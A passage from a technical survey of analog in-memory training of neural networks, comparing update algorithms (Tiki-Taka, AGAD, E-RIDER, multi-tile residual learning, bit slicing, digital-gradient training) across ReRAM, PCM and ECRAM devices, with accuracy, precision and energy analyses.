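$$Q \leftarrow (1-\eta_Q)\,Q + \eta_Q A, \qquad \text{weights used} = C + \gamma\,(A - Q).$$

Once the gradients average out to zero, $A$ fluctuates around its symmetric point, and $Q$ settles there. Before that, $Q$ also picks up some of the gradient. E-RIDER, an enhanced version, adds sign flips to prevent this. In the chopper example, the plain average of the readings 0.4 and −0.2 is 0.1, which is the symmetric point. To save programming, E-RIDER keeps an analog copy of $Q$ and refreshes it only when the sign flips. Unlike AGAD, it includes the residual in the weights that the network uses to compute gradients.

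Xiao and colleagues compared the methods on simulated ReRAM with only four or five states. The table shows each method's MNIST accuracy at the smallest and largest reference errors they tried. The errors are given as mean and standard deviation on a weight range of −1 to 1.

| Network | Reference error | Version 2 | AGAD | E-RIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0 ± 0.05 | 75.2% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
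| Convolutional | 0.4 ± 1.0 | 67.1% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| Fully connected | 0 ± 0.05 | 90.3% | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| Fully connected | 0.4 ± 1.0 | 57.8% | 90.6% | 95.1% |

E-RIDER performs best in every comparison, but digital training reaches 98 to 99% accuracy on similar networks. With so few states, correcting the reference is not enough to close the gap.

They also fine-tuned VGG-11, an image classifier with 132 million weights, on 200,000 ImageNet images. Its last two layers, with about 21 million weights, ran on simulated ReRAM with 21 states. Moving these layers to the analog devices lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 63.2%. AGAD raised it to between 63.4% and 64.1%, and E-RIDER to between 66.1% and 66.7%, depending on the reference error. E-RIDER thus recovered up to half of the loss. The other layers stayed digital and the network was already trained, so this is an easier test than training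 a whole network from scratch on analog devices.

The theoretical guarantee applies to RIDER without sign flips, when the loss has positive curvature in every direction and there is enough gradient noise. But removing the flips sharply reduced accuracy in the fully connected network. Training was stable for $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.4, and accuracy collapsed at 0.5.

Tracking also saves the calibration pulses. E-RIDER reached a given training loss on MNIST with fewer total pulses than zero-shifting followed by version 2, for every number of states tested. The relative saving depends on how many pulses one counts per image. Xiao and colleagues count five pulses per batch of 64 images, or about 4,700 per pass through MNIST, so 4,000 calibration pulses are nearly equivalent to a pass. If the array received five pulses for every image, a pass would take 300,000, and the same calibration would add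 just over 1%. Avoiding errors in the stored reference is a stronger argument for tracking.

### Larger networks

Simulating every pulse on every device is slow, so most evidence comes from networks with fewer than 250,000 weights. Rasch and colleagues' largest network was a vision transformer with 4.3 million weights, trained to sort small images into ten categories. Chopped Tiki-Taka and AGAD stayed stable under reference errors and Tiki-Taka version 2 did not, but the run was brief and done without tuning.

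IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* reports that the results for the two methods come from simulations and that larger networks still show a performance gap. Gokmen says in the article, "We still don't understand why we have that gap." His team planned to train small models on analog hardware once suitable devices became available. Version 2 had already run small tasks on ReRAM hardware, though with its reference values in digital memory.

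## How many conductance states does training need?

Estimates for training with a single array per weight matrix are a few hundred states. Li and colleagues put the usual requirement at 8 bits or more (at least 256 states), and Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations suggested 600. Most ReRAM devices have 50 or fewer. Better algorithms lower the requirement on easy tasks (AGAD came close to digital accuracy on MNIST with 20 states), but coarse steps still reduce accuracy a lot on harder ones. Engineers can either build devices with finer steps or spread each weight over several coarse devices.

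### Why coarse steps harm training more than inference

A device with 16 states covering weights from −1 to 1 has steps of 0.125. An inference chip writes each weight once and can check the result, so rounding to the nearest step causes an error of at most 0.0625. The weights then stay fixed, and Wu and colleagues point out that designers can tailor corrections to the finished network. During training, the weights keep changing, and each error affects the products that determine the next updates.

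Training also requires weight changes much smaller than one conductance step. Low-precision digital processors have the same problem and usually solve it by keeping a more precise copy of the weights for the updates. A crossbar that simply updates its weights in the array has no such copy.

Suppose that training requests an increase of 0.001. The 16-state device cannot make it, but coinciding pulses can produce one step of 0.125 with a probability of 0.008. For 125 updates or so nothing happens, and then the weight jumps. The average change is correct, but its standard deviation is 0.011, eleven times the change itself. With 1,000 states, the step is 0.002, the probability 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.001. For any requested change $r$ smaller than the step,

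$$\text{variance of one update} = r\,(\Delta w_{\min} - r).$$

When $r$ is much smaller than the step, the variance is close to $r\,\Delta w_{\min}$. Halving the learning rate halves $r$ and therefore the variance. On an ideal device, where the only randomness comes from the gradients, the same change would cut the variance to a quarter.

A lower learning rate also weakens the pull that brings a weight back to its best value. On an ideal device the noise shrinks faster than the pull, so the weight settles down. On a coarse device the two shrink together, and the weight keeps jittering with a variance of about $m\,\Delta w_{\min}/(2\mu)$, where $m$ is the average gradient size and $\mu$ the curvature. The table uses the single weight from the earlier sections, with $m$ = 0.2 and $\mu$ = 1, on a device without asymmetry:

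| States | Step | Chance of a step for a request of 0.001 | Spread of one update | Lasting jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.8% | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 5% | 0.0044 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 50% | 0.001 | 0.014 |

When the learning rate is reduced from 0.01 to 0.001, the jitter of an ideal device falls from 0.014 to 0.0045, while that of the 1,000-state device stays at 0.014. With 16 states, the jitter is larger than the offset of 0.083 that asymmetry causes in the same example. The errors still have no preferred direction, so the weight is right on average over time, but the network computes with the weight's current value.

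Li and colleagues prove a general version for plain in-array updates. Their bound on the average squared distance from the best weights has three terms. One fades with the number of updates, and one is the error floor from asymmetry. The third is $R\,\Delta w_{\min}$, where $R$ is the average over training of

$$\frac{2L}{1-r_k^2},$$

with $L$ the largest curvature of the loss and $r_k$ the largest weight at step $k$ as a fraction of the range limit. They also construct a case in which the error is at least of this order, so a better proof cannot remove the term. Because the squared distance is proportional to the step, ten times as many states bring the weights only about three times closer to their best values.

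### What devices offer

The state counts below come from a survey by Li and colleagues. The cycle variation comes from IBM's *Source code for aihwkit.simulator.presets.devices*, which contains AIHWKit's built-in models of published devices.

| Device | States | Cycle variation | Equivalent states without cycle variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReRAM array, standard hafnium oxide | 4 | 22% | 4 |
| ReRAM array, optimized material | 21 | 42% | 18 |
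| Three other ReRAM devices | 26, 40 and 50 | – | – |
| PCM | 200 | depends on the weight | – |
| Capacitor | 400 | 30% | 370 |
| ECRAM, lithium | 1,000 | 30% | 920 |
| ECRAM, metal oxide | 7,100 | 200% | 1,400 |

The equivalent count allows noisy and noiseless devices to be compared. If a step has an average size of $\Delta w_{\min}$ and varies from cycle to cycle by a standard deviation of $s$ times that size, its mean square is $\Delta w_{\min}^2(1+s^2)$, so the update noise matches that of a noiseless device whose steps are $1+s^2$ times as large. For the metal-oxide ECRAM, $s$ is 2, so the equivalent count is one fifth of the state count. Nearly a third of its pulses move the weight the wrong way, assuming Gaussian noise.

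Without this correction, state counts can be very misleading. AIHWKit also models an older ReRAM device with a step of 0.002 on a range of 2, which gives it 1,000 states, as many as lithium ECRAM. But its cycle variation is 375%, so it is equivalent to only 66 states, and even fewer with the model's additional write noise.

Other sources instead count the levels that a circuit can set and later tell apart. Circuits usually set these levels by write-and-verify, reading each device back and correcting it. This removes much of the pulse noise, so the number of levels depends mainly on how precisely the circuit can read the device and how well the device holds its value. *Electrochemical random-access memory*, a review, lists PCM at up to three bits, or eight levels, although PCM takes 200 pulse steps to cross its range. Tasnim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging ECRAM for Edge Continual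 Learning*, report 256 reliable levels for an ECRAM array they built, with less than 1% variability.

The number of conductance levels is the right measure for inference, where each weight needs to be written only once. In-array training leaves no time to check each update, so the size and noise of a single step matter more. Ankit, El Hajj and colleagues (2019), in *PANTHER*, note that write-and-verify takes tens of pulses per ReRAM device and that circuits do it one row at a time. According to Li and colleagues, hybrid designs that collect updates on capacitors and then move them to PCM need about 20 tries per transfer.

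The ReRAM figures are also somewhat optimistic because AIHWKit leaves out defective devices by default. About 10% and 13.5% of the devices in the two measured arrays were defective. Step sizes in the same arrays varied by more than 70% between devices, compared with 10% in the capacitor and ECRAM models.

ECRAM would have enough states for most of the estimates above, but it is the only family in the survey that Li and colleagues do not consider mature. *Open-loop analog programmable electrochemical memory array* reports training accuracy comparable to software, even though the writes were not checked. It also says that ECRAM still needs faster switching, fewer outlier devices in large arrays, and devices that can survive the later steps of chip fabrication and work at the low voltages of advanced chips.

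Researchers have made progress on some of these points. Tasnim and colleagues say their array could be fabricated in the wiring layers above a chip's transistors, and Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Electrochemical RAM for Energy-Efficient Analog AI Accelerators*, combined a 64 × 64 array with its driving and reading circuits. That array has 4,096 devices, as many as one row of the tile Gokmen and Vlasov proposed. Kwak and Kim still had to compensate for conductances that relax after programming and for unequal upward and downward updates.

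### Several coarse tiles for one weight matrix

Li and colleagues accept coarse ReRAM and extend residual learning from two tiles to as many as eight. Each tile counts for less than the one before it. With a scale factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the network's weights are

$$\overline{W} = W^{(0)} + \gamma W^{(1)} + \gamma^2 W^{(2)} + \dots + \gamma^N W^{(N)}.$$

Take devices with four states on a range from −1 to 1, so that each step is 0.5, and let $\gamma$ be 0.5. Ignoring asymmetry, four tiles can approximate a weight of 0.3 as follows:

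| Tile | Counts for | Value stored | Total so far | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.0125 |

A single device would have been off by 0.2. In principle, the best scale factor is one divided by the number of states, here 0.25, because the full range of each tile then covers exactly one step of the tile before it. Three tiles with this factor would reach the same 0.3125, but the device in the finest tile would have to sit at the end of its range, where a ReRAM device barely responds to further pulses in the same direction. Li and colleagues therefore choose a somewhat larger factor and accept some overlap between tiles.

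Nobody knows the best weights in advance, so the tiles have to find these values by training:

1. The forward and backward products use all tiles together. Amplifiers scale each tile's output by its factor, and the circuit adds the results.
2. The gradient goes only to the finest tile, as an ordinary in-array update.
3. At set intervals, the finest tile passes its values on to the next coarser one, column by column, as in Tiki-Taka.
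4. That tile passes its values on to the next coarser tile in the same way, but less often, and so on up to tile 0.

Each transfer only needs to get the direction of the correction right, so the circuit does not need to verify what it writes. If a coarse device overshoots, training then adjusts the finer tiles to cancel the new error.

The tiles must update at different rates. When a device in tile 0 moves by one step of 0.5, the matching device in tile 1 needs two steps, a move of 1.0, to compensate. If tile 0 moved again before tile 1 had finished, tile 1 would be correcting an error that no longer existed. In the theory, each coarser tile therefore stays fixed while the finer one takes on the order of $1/\gamma$ steps.

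Li and colleagues prove that the remaining squared error is at most of the order of

$$\gamma^{2N/3}\,(\sigma\,\Delta w_{\min})^{2/3},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the gradient noise. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, each additional tile lowers this bound by 37%. The price is time. The number of updates in the analysis grows by a factor of $1/\gamma^2$ per tile, which is 4 for $\gamma$ = 0.5 and 100 for $\gamma$ = 0.1. The proof also requires a loss with positive curvature in every direction, symmetric points at zero and a $\gamma$ of at most 0.41.

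The image-classification experiments depart from these conditions. With four states, Li and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 0.5, above the limit. With 16 states they used 0.1, but made each transfer interval only twice as long as the one before, rather than about ten times as long, as the theory would suggest. They also added a warm start, in which the finest tile first feeds tile 0 directly until the training loss stops falling, then tile 1, and so on. The evidence that the method works on real networks therefore comes more from simulation than from the theorem.

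### Results on ResNet-34

ResNet-34 is a 34-layer image classifier. Li and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images in 10 and 100 categories. The table gives test accuracy in percent:

| Task and device | Tiki-Taka | Tiki-Taka, version 2 | 4 tiles | 6 tiles | 8 tiles | Digital-gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 states | 11.7 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
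| CIFAR-10, 16 states | 58.0 | 84.3 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 states | 9.8 | 11.3 | 63.3 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 16 states | 26.7 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 73.2 |

The improvement is largest on CIFAR-100 with four states, where version 2 of Tiki-Taka almost fails and eight tiles come within a point of digital-gradient training. With 16 states, version 2 does much better, and the extra tiles add seven points. Some of the differences probably come from tuning. Version 2 did better on CIFAR-10 with four states than with 16, which is hard to attribute to the devices, and eight tiles did worse than six in one row.

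Only the last two of the network's four groups of layers and the final classifier were analog. They contain more than 90% of the weights, but the early layers, whose errors would affect everything after them, stayed digital. The converters were also nearly ideal.

Accuracy fell sharply when Li and colleagues moved one more group of layers onto analog tiles, although their 80-state devices had five times as many states as the best in the table. On CIFAR-100, version 2 of Tiki-Taka reached 34.8%, training with seven tiles reached 50.8% and digital-gradient training reached 58.1%. All three methods had done far better with 16 states and fewer analog layers. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that build up from layer to layer. Too few states can hardly be the main reason, because the devices had more states than before and even digital-gradient training lost 15 points.

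They also trained a small transformer with 10.65 million weights to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, using four-state devices and imperfect converters. Training with four tiles gave a loss of 2.60, compared with 2.61 for version 2 of Tiki-Taka and 2.72 for digital-gradient training. None of the methods learned the text well, since even the lowest loss is equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely characters. By the same measure, Gokmen's recurrent network reached 4.8 characters on *War and Peace* with 15-state devices.

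### Bit slicing

Bit slicing, an older way to combine coarse devices, stores different digits of a number on different crossbars. Inference chips use it with fixed weights. Ankit and colleagues adapted it to in-array updates in their simulated accelerator, PANTHER.

PANTHER represents one number by the length of a pulse on the row and the other by the height of a pulse on the column, instead of relying on random coincidences. The change in a device therefore depends on the product of the two numbers. Converters for 16-bit pulses would use too much power, so the circuit sends the row's number one bit at a time and splits the column's number into 4-bit pieces, one for each crossbar.

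Updates can make digits overflow, which does not happen during inference. In decimal terms, adding 5 to 47 turns its last digit into 12. Carrying the 1 to the next crossbar immediately would require reading and rewriting devices row by row. PANTHER instead gives each slice extra range, so that it can hold the 12 and still be used in products. Every 1,024 steps, the circuit reads out the slices and carries the surplus, turning 4 and 12 into 5 and 2. This adds at most 4.8% to the energy and time.

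This scheme uses 39 bits to store a 32-bit weight, split across eight slices of 4 to 6 bits. The lower slices get more bits because most updates are small and affect those slices. With 3 bits per slice, many devices in the lowest slice became stuck at the end of their range, and training accuracy stayed very low. In simulations of a 16-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, the 39-bit arrangement performed about as well as ordinary software.

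However, the accuracy simulation included only rounding and overflow, not noisy or asymmetric steps. Wu and colleagues note that PANTHER assumes precise control of the weights. Bit slicing depends on such control much more than residual learning does. If one step in a slice is supposed to equal 16 steps in the slice below, an error of a tenth of a step equals 1.6 steps in the lower slice, and the scheme has no direct way to correct it. The 6-bit slices also need 64 levels per device, which is more than the number of steps in any ReRAM device in the survey.

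Tasnim and colleagues tested slicing with less ideal devices. They simulated a small network that learned MNIST digits while rehearsing stored examples of earlier data, and split 8-bit weights over several devices when the memory was ReRAM or PCM:

| Bits per device | ECRAM | ReRAM | PCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 72.5% | 59.8% | – |
| 8 | 84.2% | – | – |

A graphics processor reached 90.9% on the same task. More bits per device help, but ECRAM also outperforms ReRAM and PCM at equal precision. Tasnim and colleagues attribute this to the strong nonlinearity and asymmetry of ReRAM and PCM, which slicing does not remove. They also think 2-bit ReRAM did worse than 4-bit ReRAM because it needs larger arrays, which add more noise.

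### What the extra arrays cost

Residual learning adds little time. Li and colleagues estimate that updating one 512 × 512 matrix takes at most 95.9 nanoseconds, however many tiles it uses. They assume that each tile receives half as many updates as the next finer one. If the finest tile needs 25 nanoseconds of pulses per example, together the tiles need 25 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or at most 50 nanoseconds. Reading the tiles for the transfers adds at most 40 nanoseconds, and digital scaling adds about 6. Version 2 of Tiki-Taka takes 56.3 nanoseconds under the same assumptions.

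The method needs little digital memory because it doesn't use a digital matrix. For ResNet-18, it buffers only 50 kilobytes of inputs and errors, compared with 10.6 megabytes for version 2 of Tiki-Taka.

Unless manufacturers stack the tiles, array area grows in proportion to their number, so eight tiles with their references take up eight times the area of one tile with its reference and four times that of Tiki-Taka. Without stacking, the 100-tile chip from the 2016 study would hold about 210 million weights instead of 1.7 billion.

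Energy use is the more serious drawback, because every forward and backward product has to run on all the tiles. For a small network with about 199,000 weights, Li and colleagues estimate that each image takes 12.8 nanojoules for the updates plus 9.4 for each tile, compared with 83.2 for digital-gradient training. Seven tiles would therefore use slightly less energy than digital-gradient training (78.6 nanojoules), and eight would use slightly more (88). The estimate gives every tile its own converters. The total would be lower if the tiles shared ADCs, which is possible because the circuit adds their outputs before converting them.

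By the same reasoning, using eight complete tiles per matrix would lower the 2016 tile's efficiency from 210 TOPS/W to about 26. If the eight tiles shared only one set of ADCs, it would be about 47. Rubin reaches 7 TOPS/W at FP8 and 14 at FP4, so coarse devices would remove much of the remaining advantage over digital chips.

PANTHER's precision also reduces its energy savings. It uses at most 8 times less energy than a digital design in the same chip technology, whereas Marinella and colleagues calculated a factor of 430 for a single 8-bit tile. The two comparisons use different digital designs, but PANTHER also needs eight crossbars for every product. Its slices hold more bits than inference would require, so they need higher-resolution ADCs, which raises the energy used for the products by 17.5% compared with 2-bit slices.

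The in-array update makes up for this only when updates are frequent. When the weights changed after every example, PANTHER used 31 to 54 times less energy in fully connected layers than a ReRAM design that reads and rewrites its weights row by row. The advantage fell to between 1.6 and 2.2 times with batches of 64 examples, and to about 1.2 times with batches of 1,024.

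## What is gained and lost when the weight gradient is computed digitally?

Digital-gradient training computes the forward and backward products on crossbars and the weight gradient in digital circuits. In simulations, it usually tolerates coarse, asymmetric devices better than in-array updates do, and it works with the optimizers needed to train language models. However, about a third of the arithmetic in linear layers stays digital, which limits the saving in those layers to a factor of about three unless the gradient can be computed more efficiently.

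### A buffer for changes too small to write

Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, give every weight an entry in a digital buffer. After the crossbars have computed the two products for a training example, the scheme continues as follows:

1. Digital circuits multiply the errors by the inputs and the learning rate, and add each result to the buffer entry of its weight.
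2. They divide each entry by the device's average step and round toward zero. This gives the number of pulses to send.
3. The device receives these pulses, and the circuits subtract the same number of average steps from the entry.

Suppose a device has steps of 0.01 and every example calls for an increase of 0.003. After four examples the buffer holds 0.012, so the device gets one pulse and 0.002 stays in the buffer. An in-array update would have made a full step with a probability of 0.3 on each example.

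The system does not read the device back after a pulse, so if the pulse raises the weight by 0.006 instead of 0.01, the buffer does not record the shortfall. But the next forward product uses the actual weight, so later gradients tend to compensate for the shortfall.

Nandakumar and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST with 198,760 weights, each stored in a pair of PCM devices on a chip. A computer calculated the matrix products from the measured conductances. The network reached 97.73% accuracy, compared with 98.30% in software. In a simulation of the same devices without the buffer, accuracy reached only 83%. The buffer also cut device updates by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with changing every weight after every image.

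In simulations of larger networks, a convolutional network with 1.5 million weights reached 86.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.2% in 32-bit arithmetic, and a recurrent network with 3.3 million weights roughly matched its digital version. Another test used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Even in ordinary digital training, this pair converged only when the gradient was averaged over 100 images and the optimizer used momentum, a running average of past gradients. Digital-gradient training can do both, whereas plain in-array updates write each example's gradient to the devices as it arrives.

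### Large terms that nearly cancel

The gradient for a batch is a sum with one term per example, or per word fragment in a language model. These terms often have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. Wu and colleagues measure this cancellation by dividing the sum of the terms' absolute values by the absolute value of their sum. In their example of two terms, +10.0 and −9.9, the ratio is 19.9/0.1 = 199.

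Rounding can easily erase such sums. In the tested FP8 format, neighboring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1 apart, so −9.9 rounds to −10 and the sum becomes zero.

Wu and colleagues found substantial cancellation in all six types of weight matrix in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare. This is expected near the end of training. If 16,384 independent terms average about zero, the typical cancellation factor is around 150. They then recomputed the sums for thousands of weights, rounding the running total after every addition. With FP8, the result soon had little relation to the true gradient, and even 16-bit numbers gave considerable errors where cancellation was strong. Digital chips normally avoid this by keeping the running total in a more precise format than the terms.

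Another of their tests is less convincing. They rounded the weights, the activations or the gradients of a digital transformer to FP8, and training failed only when they rounded the gradients. But the smallest positive number in this format is about 0.002. The loss was an average over 16,384 characters, so the error at any single output was below 1/16,384, or about 0.00006, and would have rounded to zero. Digital FP8 training avoids this by scaling gradients up before rounding them, but the description of the test doesn't mention scaling. The failure may therefore have been due more to the format's limited range than to its low precision.

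The argument about running totals still applies to crossbars. With in-array updates, the device itself holds the running total, and its uneven steps distort every term added to it. In the linear ReRAM model at a weight of 0.5, upward changes are half the requested size and downward changes are one and a half times the requested size. With a learning rate of 0.001, the two terms should change the weight by +0.0100 and −0.0099. The device instead makes changes of +0.0050 and −0.0149, so the weight falls by 0.0099 instead of rising by 0.0001. If digital circuits add the terms first, only 0.0001 enters the buffer. With steps of 0.001, the device gets one upward pulse after ten such pairs. The pulse raises the weight by 0.0005, half the intended amount but in the right direction.

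The same effect shrinks the lasting offset that asymmetry causes. The single weight from the earlier sections, with a best value of 0.5 and gradient noise of ±0.2, settles at 0.417 under plain in-array updates. If digital circuits instead average its gradient over 100 examples, with a learning rate of 0.01 and steps of 0.001, the noise in the average is about 0.02. Each batch then moves the buffer entry by about 0.0002 in a random direction, so a full step takes about 25 to 30 batches to build up. The device receives so few unnecessary pulses that the weight settles at about 0.498. Lowering the learning rate makes these pulses rarer still and reduces the offset further, whereas under in-array updates the offset would stay at 0.083.

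Wu and colleagues also examined how often to write a digitally computed gradient to the devices. They took a single layer, a fixed batch of 128 examples and perfectly symmetric devices, and wrote the accumulated change in 1 to 128 installments. More installments gave a larger total error because each one adds rounding and programming errors.

### Transformers with up to 123.6 million weights

*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, calls this way of splitting the work between analog and digital circuits a promising direction, but considers the broad applicability of analog training an open problem. The September 2026 simulations by Wu and colleagues are the largest test of this split so far. Wu and colleagues kept the buffer from the 2020 scheme and changed three other things.

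**The optimizer** is AdamW, a standard choice for language models. For every weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients change at a similar rate to those with large ones. Coinciding pulses cannot rescale updates this way because each change they make is proportional to one input times one error. With a digital gradient, AdamW can run and its result goes into the buffer.

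**The weight mapping** lets a layer with small weights use much of the device's conductance range. Wide layers need small initial weights, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for 768 inputs and 0.01 for 3,072. On a device with a range from −1 to 1 and steps of 0.002, a standard deviation of 0.01 would span only five steps. The mapping spreads the conductances over a fixed share of the range, whatever the layer's width, and multiplies the crossbar's output by a small scale factor. If the standard deviation of the conductances is a third of the distance from zero to the limit, it spans 167 steps. For the layer with 3,072 inputs, the scale factor is then 0.03, and one pulse changes the weight by 0.00006. The drawback is that no weight in this layer can exceed 0.03 in magnitude.

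**The converter ranges** follow the size of the signals, so that the converters neither clip large values nor waste their resolution on small ones.

Every weight matrix ran on simulated lithium ECRAM, including the one that turns the network's final values into word predictions. Attention scores, normalization and other nonlinear steps stayed digital. Wu and colleagues trained five models from scratch on web text, with about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model processed about 2.5 billion tokens. The table gives the final losses for the three smallest:

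| Weights | 2020 scheme | 2020 scheme with Adam | Full method | Digital training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 million | 10.77 | 10.60 | 6.61 | 6.35 |
| 16.0 million | 10.85 | 10.56 | 5.62 | 5.30 |
| 29.9 million | 10.83 | 10.74 | 4.87 | 4.55 |

Guessing at random among the 50,257 possible tokens gives a loss of 10.82, so the 2020 scheme learned almost nothing here. A digital gradient is not enough, even with a better optimizer.

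Across the five model sizes, the loss fell with the number of weights $N$ as $N^{-0.231}$ for analog training and $N^{-0.238}$ for digital training. Doubling both the model size and the amount of training text therefore lowers the analog loss by 14.8% and the digital loss by 15.2%. Analog training gave a higher loss at every size. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so the small difference between the exponents could be chance. Their fits also omit the part of the loss that no model can remove, which makes them unreliable for predicting the loss of much larger models.

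At 29.9 million weights, the analog loss is 7% higher than the digital loss. Based on the analog fit, an analog model would need about 34% more weights and 34% more text to match the digital loss, or 1.8 times as much arithmetic. For the smallest model, the factor is about 1.4.

Other optimizers might close some of the gap. Wu and colleagues tried seven on the Shakespeare task without tuning each one. With eight layers, Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average, reached a loss of 1.783 on simulated crossbars, lower than the 1.826 of digital AdamW. But digital training with Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole, reached 1.725, so comparing only with digital AdamW makes analog training look slightly better than it is.

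### Noise and the choice of device

For their noise tests, Wu and colleagues used a generic device with 1,200 states and transformers of two to eight layers, again on Shakespeare. They raised one source of randomness at a time:

- Device variation, here in the step size and the ends of the range, had little effect over a wide span but did severe damage at the largest values. The test went up to a standard deviation of 2,000%, far beyond the usual assumption of 30%.
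- Cycle variation had a limit too, so a digital gradient widens the margin for random steps without removing it.
- Noise on the inputs of the crossbar raised the error faster than noise on its outputs, over ranges of up to 8% of the DAC's limit and 2.5% of the ADC's.

The output noise in the last test reached 0.3 in absolute terms, five times the limit of 0.06 that Gokmen and Vlasov set for in-array updates. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the newer method rescales signals before each product.

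The choice of device made more difference. The next table shows the loss of an eight-layer transformer with about 220,000 weights on AIHWKit's models of measured devices. The last column again converts the loss into the equivalent number of equally likely characters.

| Device | Nominal states | Loss | Equally likely characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital training | – | 1.842 | 6.3 |
| ECRAM, lithium | 1,000 | 1.864 | 6.4 |
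| Capacitor | 400 | 1.870 | 6.5 |
| ECRAM, metal oxide | 7,089 | 1.879 | 6.5 |
| ReRAM array, optimized material | 21 | 2.043 | 7.7 |
| ReRAM, first fit | 1,480 | 2.169 | 8.7 |
| ReRAM, second fit | 1,000 | 2.249 | 9.5 |
| ReRAM array, standard hafnium oxide | 4 | 2.267 | 9.7 |
| PCM | 200 | 2.789 | 16.3 |

The number of states a device has only weakly predicts how well it ranks. A capacitor with 400 states performs as well as ECRAM with 7,089, and a ReRAM device with 21 states outperforms two devices with 1,000 or more.

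Those two are different fits to the same ReRAM measurements, and both are extremely noisy. The first has a cycle variation of 500%, which makes its update noise as large as that of a noiseless device with 57 states. Its upward and downward steps also differ from their average by about 26%, five times the imbalance that in-array updates tolerated in 2016. But 57 states is more than 21, and the second fit does even worse despite having no average imbalance, so there must be another cause.

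It is probably write noise, a random error in the conductance that AIHWKit draws afresh every time a device receives a pulse. In the first fit, its standard deviation is 75 steps, or 0.10 on a range from −1 to 1. The 21-state device has slightly more noise, about 0.13, but its steps are 70 times as large, so the buffer takes far longer to fill and the device is written much less often. The error does not change between writes, so training can adapt the other weights to it. On the devices with fine steps, the error keeps changing and training has little time to adapt. If this explanation is right, fine steps are a disadvantage unless each write is also accurate.

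PCM may have ranked last mainly because of how the simulation used it. The simulation represents each weight with a single PCM device whose steps are strongly uneven and whose range starts at zero. Nandakumar and colleagues got good results from pairs of PCM devices that receive only upward pulses. They also reached 97.47% accuracy on MNIST with a single device per weight, after giving the buffer different step sizes for increases and decreases. A similar adjustment might help the ReRAM fit with the 26% imbalance.

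Even the four-state ReRAM did better than the loss of 2.72 that Li and colleagues reported for four-state devices with digital gradients on a much larger Shakespeare model. The two results are not directly comparable because the device models and converters differ, but the improvement fits the evidence that the weight mapping and the optimizer matter a great deal. On the generic device with eight layers, the full method reached a loss of about 1.89, and removing all converter and read errors lowered it to 1.85, close to digital training. Most of the remaining gap to digital training in that test therefore came from reading the crossbar rather than writing to it.

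### The part that stays digital

In a linear layer, the forward product, the backward product and the weight gradient take about equally many operations. If crossbars made both products free and the gradient cost as much as before, a third of the original cost would remain. With products that are $A$ times cheaper,

$$\text{saving} = \frac{3}{1 + 2/A}.$$

The 2016 tile's 30-fold advantage over Rubin at FP8 gives a 2.8-fold saving. A threefold advantage, like that of the 2016 chip with ordinary processor cores, gives a 1.8-fold saving. Better crossbars hardly help beyond a certain point, because even an infinite advantage would give only a threefold saving.

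The table shows how computing the gradient digitally affects the energy used per training example in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. It uses the 2016 energy budget for crossbars and Rubin's peak FP8 efficiency for digital arithmetic. It leaves out nonlinear functions, memory traffic and, in the second row, the pulses that write the finished update.

| Scheme | Two products | Gradient or update | Total | Saving |
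|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully digital | 9.6 µJ | 4.8 µJ | 14.4 µJ | – |
| Digital-gradient training | 0.32 µJ | 4.8 µJ | 5.1 µJ | 2.8× |
| In-array updates, one array | 0.32 µJ | 0.04 µJ | 0.36 µJ | 40× |
| In-array updates, eight coarse tiles | 2.6 µJ | 0.2 µJ | 2.8 µJ | 5× |

The third row assumes plain updates, which need nearly symmetric devices. AGAD's extra readings would reduce the saving from 40 to roughly 30. The last row applies the multi-tile method of Li and colleagues, with separate converters for every tile. For devices with only a few states, the choice is between a fivefold saving with eight tiles and a 2.8-fold saving with one tile and usually better accuracy. If the analog model also needs 1.4 to 1.8 times as much arithmetic to reach the same loss, as in the transformer simulations, the 2.8-fold saving drops to between 1.6 and 2.

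Computing the gradient digitally is also slower. Rasch and colleagues estimate that a digital-gradient update takes about fifty times as long as one with AGAD. Writing the pulses takes less than 1% of that time, because the circuit writes once per batch of 100 examples, and digital arithmetic takes the rest. For the largest matrix in ResNet-18, Li and colleagues put the update time at 13,528 nanoseconds with a digital gradient and 143 nanoseconds with their multi-tile method. Training this network with digital gradients also requires 17 megabytes of digital storage for gradients, inputs and errors, compared with 50 kilobytes for the multi-tile method.

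These times depend on how much digital hardware one assumes. To match AGAD's speed, each 512 × 512 crossbar would need about 14 trillion digital operations per second, 80 times the assumed amount. A single Rubin chip could supply that to about 1,200 crossbars. Power is the harder constraint. A 4,096 × 4,096 tile uses 2 watts, but a digital processor as efficient as Rubin would need 30 watts to compute gradients at the tile's speed.

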